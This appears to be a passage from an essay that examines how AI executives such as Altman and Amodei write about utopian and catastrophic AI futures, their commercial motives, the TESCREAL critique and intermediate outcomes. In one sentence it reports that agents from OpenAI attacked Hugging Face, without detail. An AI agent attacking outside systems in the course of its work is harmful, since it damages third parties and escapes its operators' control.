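Commercial interest is the simplest explanation for leaving out catastrophe. When Altman published "The Intelligence Age", OpenAI was reportedly close to raising about $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion. Axios noted that this gave him a strong incentive to describe how valuable AI could become.

Some of the dates do not fit this explanation. OpenAI wrote of boundless downside in February 2023, a month after Microsoft announced a further investment of several billion dollars. OpenAI was also unusually frank in its terms for investors. It warned them that they might lose everything, and advised them to think of their investment in the spirit of a donation because nobody knew what role money would play after general AI arrived. But this warning covered the possible success of AI as well as the failure of the company, so an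 investor could take the worst case to be a world so rich that investment returns no longer mattered.

A share prospectus would be a better test, because US law requires a company to tell investors about the main risks of buying its shares. Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to US regulators by September 2026, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Because the draft is confidential, outsiders can't compare its account of the risks with Amodei's essays. Even a published prospectus would be an imperfect test, because it has to describe risks to the shareholders' investment, and human extinction doesn't fit easily into that category.

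Altman's beliefs may also have changed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* argued in 2023 that he was sincere and had been consistent since his 2015 posts. But by October 2025, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he worried more about AI systems accidentally persuading people of things than about an AI deliberately taking over. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that the approach to superintelligence had so far been much less strange than one would expect. Someone who had watched hundreds of millions of people use AI without disaster might well become less afraid. That is a weak reason to be less afraid, though, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky never expected systems as limited as those of 2025 to take over the world.

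A change of belief would also explain why Amodei wrote a hopeful essay in 2024 and then called for slower progress in his 2026 essay. The events that he says changed his mind about pacing happened between the two. Altman agreed with him just weeks after agents from Altman's own company had attacked Hugging Face.

Audience probably also explains part of the difference. Essays for the general public tend to open with diseases and living standards, while safety policies are for regulators and researchers. Yet *We Must Pace the Frontier* also opens with the benefits, and Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He may open this way because he thinks readers will dismiss warnings from someone who seems hostile to technology, or because the benefits are his reason for building AI.

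### The charge that doom sells

Some critics make the opposite accusation, that companies talk about catastrophe because it is good for business. They argue that a product sounds more powerful if it might destroy the world, and that frightened governments might pass rules only the largest companies can afford to follow. Andreessen made the argument about regulation in 2023, comparing supporters of AI regulation to the "Baptists and bootleggers" who favoured banning alcohol in the United States, the Baptists because they believed drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because they profited from the ban. In his comparison, the bootleggers are AI executives who want protection from new competitors.

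Amodei's warnings attracted the same suspicion. Quartz read "The Adolescence of Technology" partly as a "positioning statement" for Anthropic, and Alberto reports that some readers took *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a marketing ploy ahead of the company's public share sale. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects this reading and sees Amodei as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and trying to shape regulation in its own favour.

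Critics can therefore attribute both silence about catastrophe and warnings about it to commercial interest, so an essay's content is poor evidence of its author's motives. Suppose a company interested only in money would publish a warning like Amodei's 60% of the time, and a sincerely worried one would do so 80% of the time. Reading the warning should raise the odds that the company is sincere by only a third (0.8 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.33). If the figures for an action that reduced the company's profits were 10% and 50%, taking that action would raise the odds fivefold.

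Companies' actions are therefore more informative, but their record is mixed. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before any other company had agreed to, and Amodei says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. TheZvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not.

OpenAI's record on regulation is also disputed. In April 2026 it published policy ideas for superintelligence, which Altman compared to the New Deal. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". They pointed to Leading the Future, a political group that receives money from OpenAI's president and Andreessen's firm. The group was campaigning against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Nathan Calvin of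 Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, also accused OpenAI of using intimidation to weaken a similar law in California. These accusations come from OpenAI's opponents. If they are right, they are evidence against the idea that OpenAI warns of disaster in order to get regulation, since a company with that aim would support such laws. They would also be a reason not to take its warnings at face value.

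Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shows that readers don't need to settle Amodei's motives. Karpf agrees with him that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and claiming a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf concludes that nobody should leave the industry to regulate itself. A warning can be sincere, profitable and correct at once, and whether AI is dangerous does not depend on who gains from people believing it.

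### Gebru and Torres on the common roots of both visions

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the visions of utopia and catastrophe come from the same source. "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024) groups together seven movements (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) and traces them back to twentieth-century eugenics, which also aimed to produce better kinds of human being. In their view, people who promise paradise through general AI and people who fear it will kill everyone both believe it will decide humanity's future. They say both groups have drawn money and attention to building it, and away from the harm that existing systems do to workers and minorities.

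They also argue, on engineering grounds, that nobody can show that a system meant to do everything is safe, because nobody can specify its conditions of use. An engineer can test a bridge or a medical device because its purpose and conditions of use are known. They recommend building systems with narrow, well-defined purposes instead.

There is good evidence for the personal connections. Altman recommended Bostrom's book before he co-founded OpenAI, and he thanked Amodei for help with his own warnings. In 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky, who had long warned that general AI would kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to speed up its development, partly by getting many people interested in it.

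James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023, when Torres and Gebru were using the term publicly but had not yet published their paper. They argued that the theory resembles a conspiracy theory and ignores the long left-wing tradition of hoping for liberation through technology. Ozy Brennan replied in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 that the label hides large disagreements between the groups it covers. Some effective altruists, for example, work mainly on malaria or farm animals and have little interest in general AI.

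These objections weaken the claim that the seven movements form a single ideology, but not the narrower historical point that the same small circle of writers gave many AI executives both their hopes and their fears. That history explains why company essays so often consider only the two extremes. It does not show that either extreme is unlikely, because a belief with a bad history can still be true. The engineering argument does not depend on this history, including its connection to eugenics.

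### Intermediate outcomes in company visions

Company essays mention many partial harms. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it did not expect "an unqualified utopia". In 2025 Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and some things to "go really wrong". He also feared that AI could become a tool for the rich, a future close to the one in which abundance reaches only a few. Zuckerberg warned of an intermediate outcome too, writing that unnamed rivals, unlike Meta, wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a "dole" from the proceeds.

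But these harms would have to last to count as an intermediate outcome, and Altman treats most of them as temporary. In *The Gentle Singularity* he expects people to learn from their mistakes and adapt, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. He wants to avoid concentrating superintelligence in too few hands, but he does not consider whether it could make a mistake permanent. He also writes that people with abundant intelligence and energy could in theory have anything else, adding "good governance" in brackets as a requirement. This comes close to the premise that an aligned superintelligence would solve every other problem. If governance fails, people could have the wealth and health he describes but be permanently powerless.

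Amodei gives more attention to the possibility of a mixed outcome. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy or peace. He wrote that AI could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, and that the triumph of liberal democracy was "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. A world with excellent medicine and lasting dictatorships would follow naturally from these expectations.

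Amodei's remedy carries a similar danger. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority, offer its benefits to countries that joined, and perhaps turn a temporary lead into a durable one. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. This lock-in would be good only if the leading countries stayed democratic and used their power well. Amodei recognised that there would still be a struggle between democracy and autocracy inside each country.

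The good futures in these essays may fall between utopia and catastrophe. In Altman's 2030s, people still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, and Amodei mainly hopes for long, healthy lives in prosperous democracies. Both visions are far more modest than Yudkowsky's apotheosis. They could be close to the best possible if value has a low ceiling, but on a linear scale, humanity could get everything the companies have promised and still achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value.
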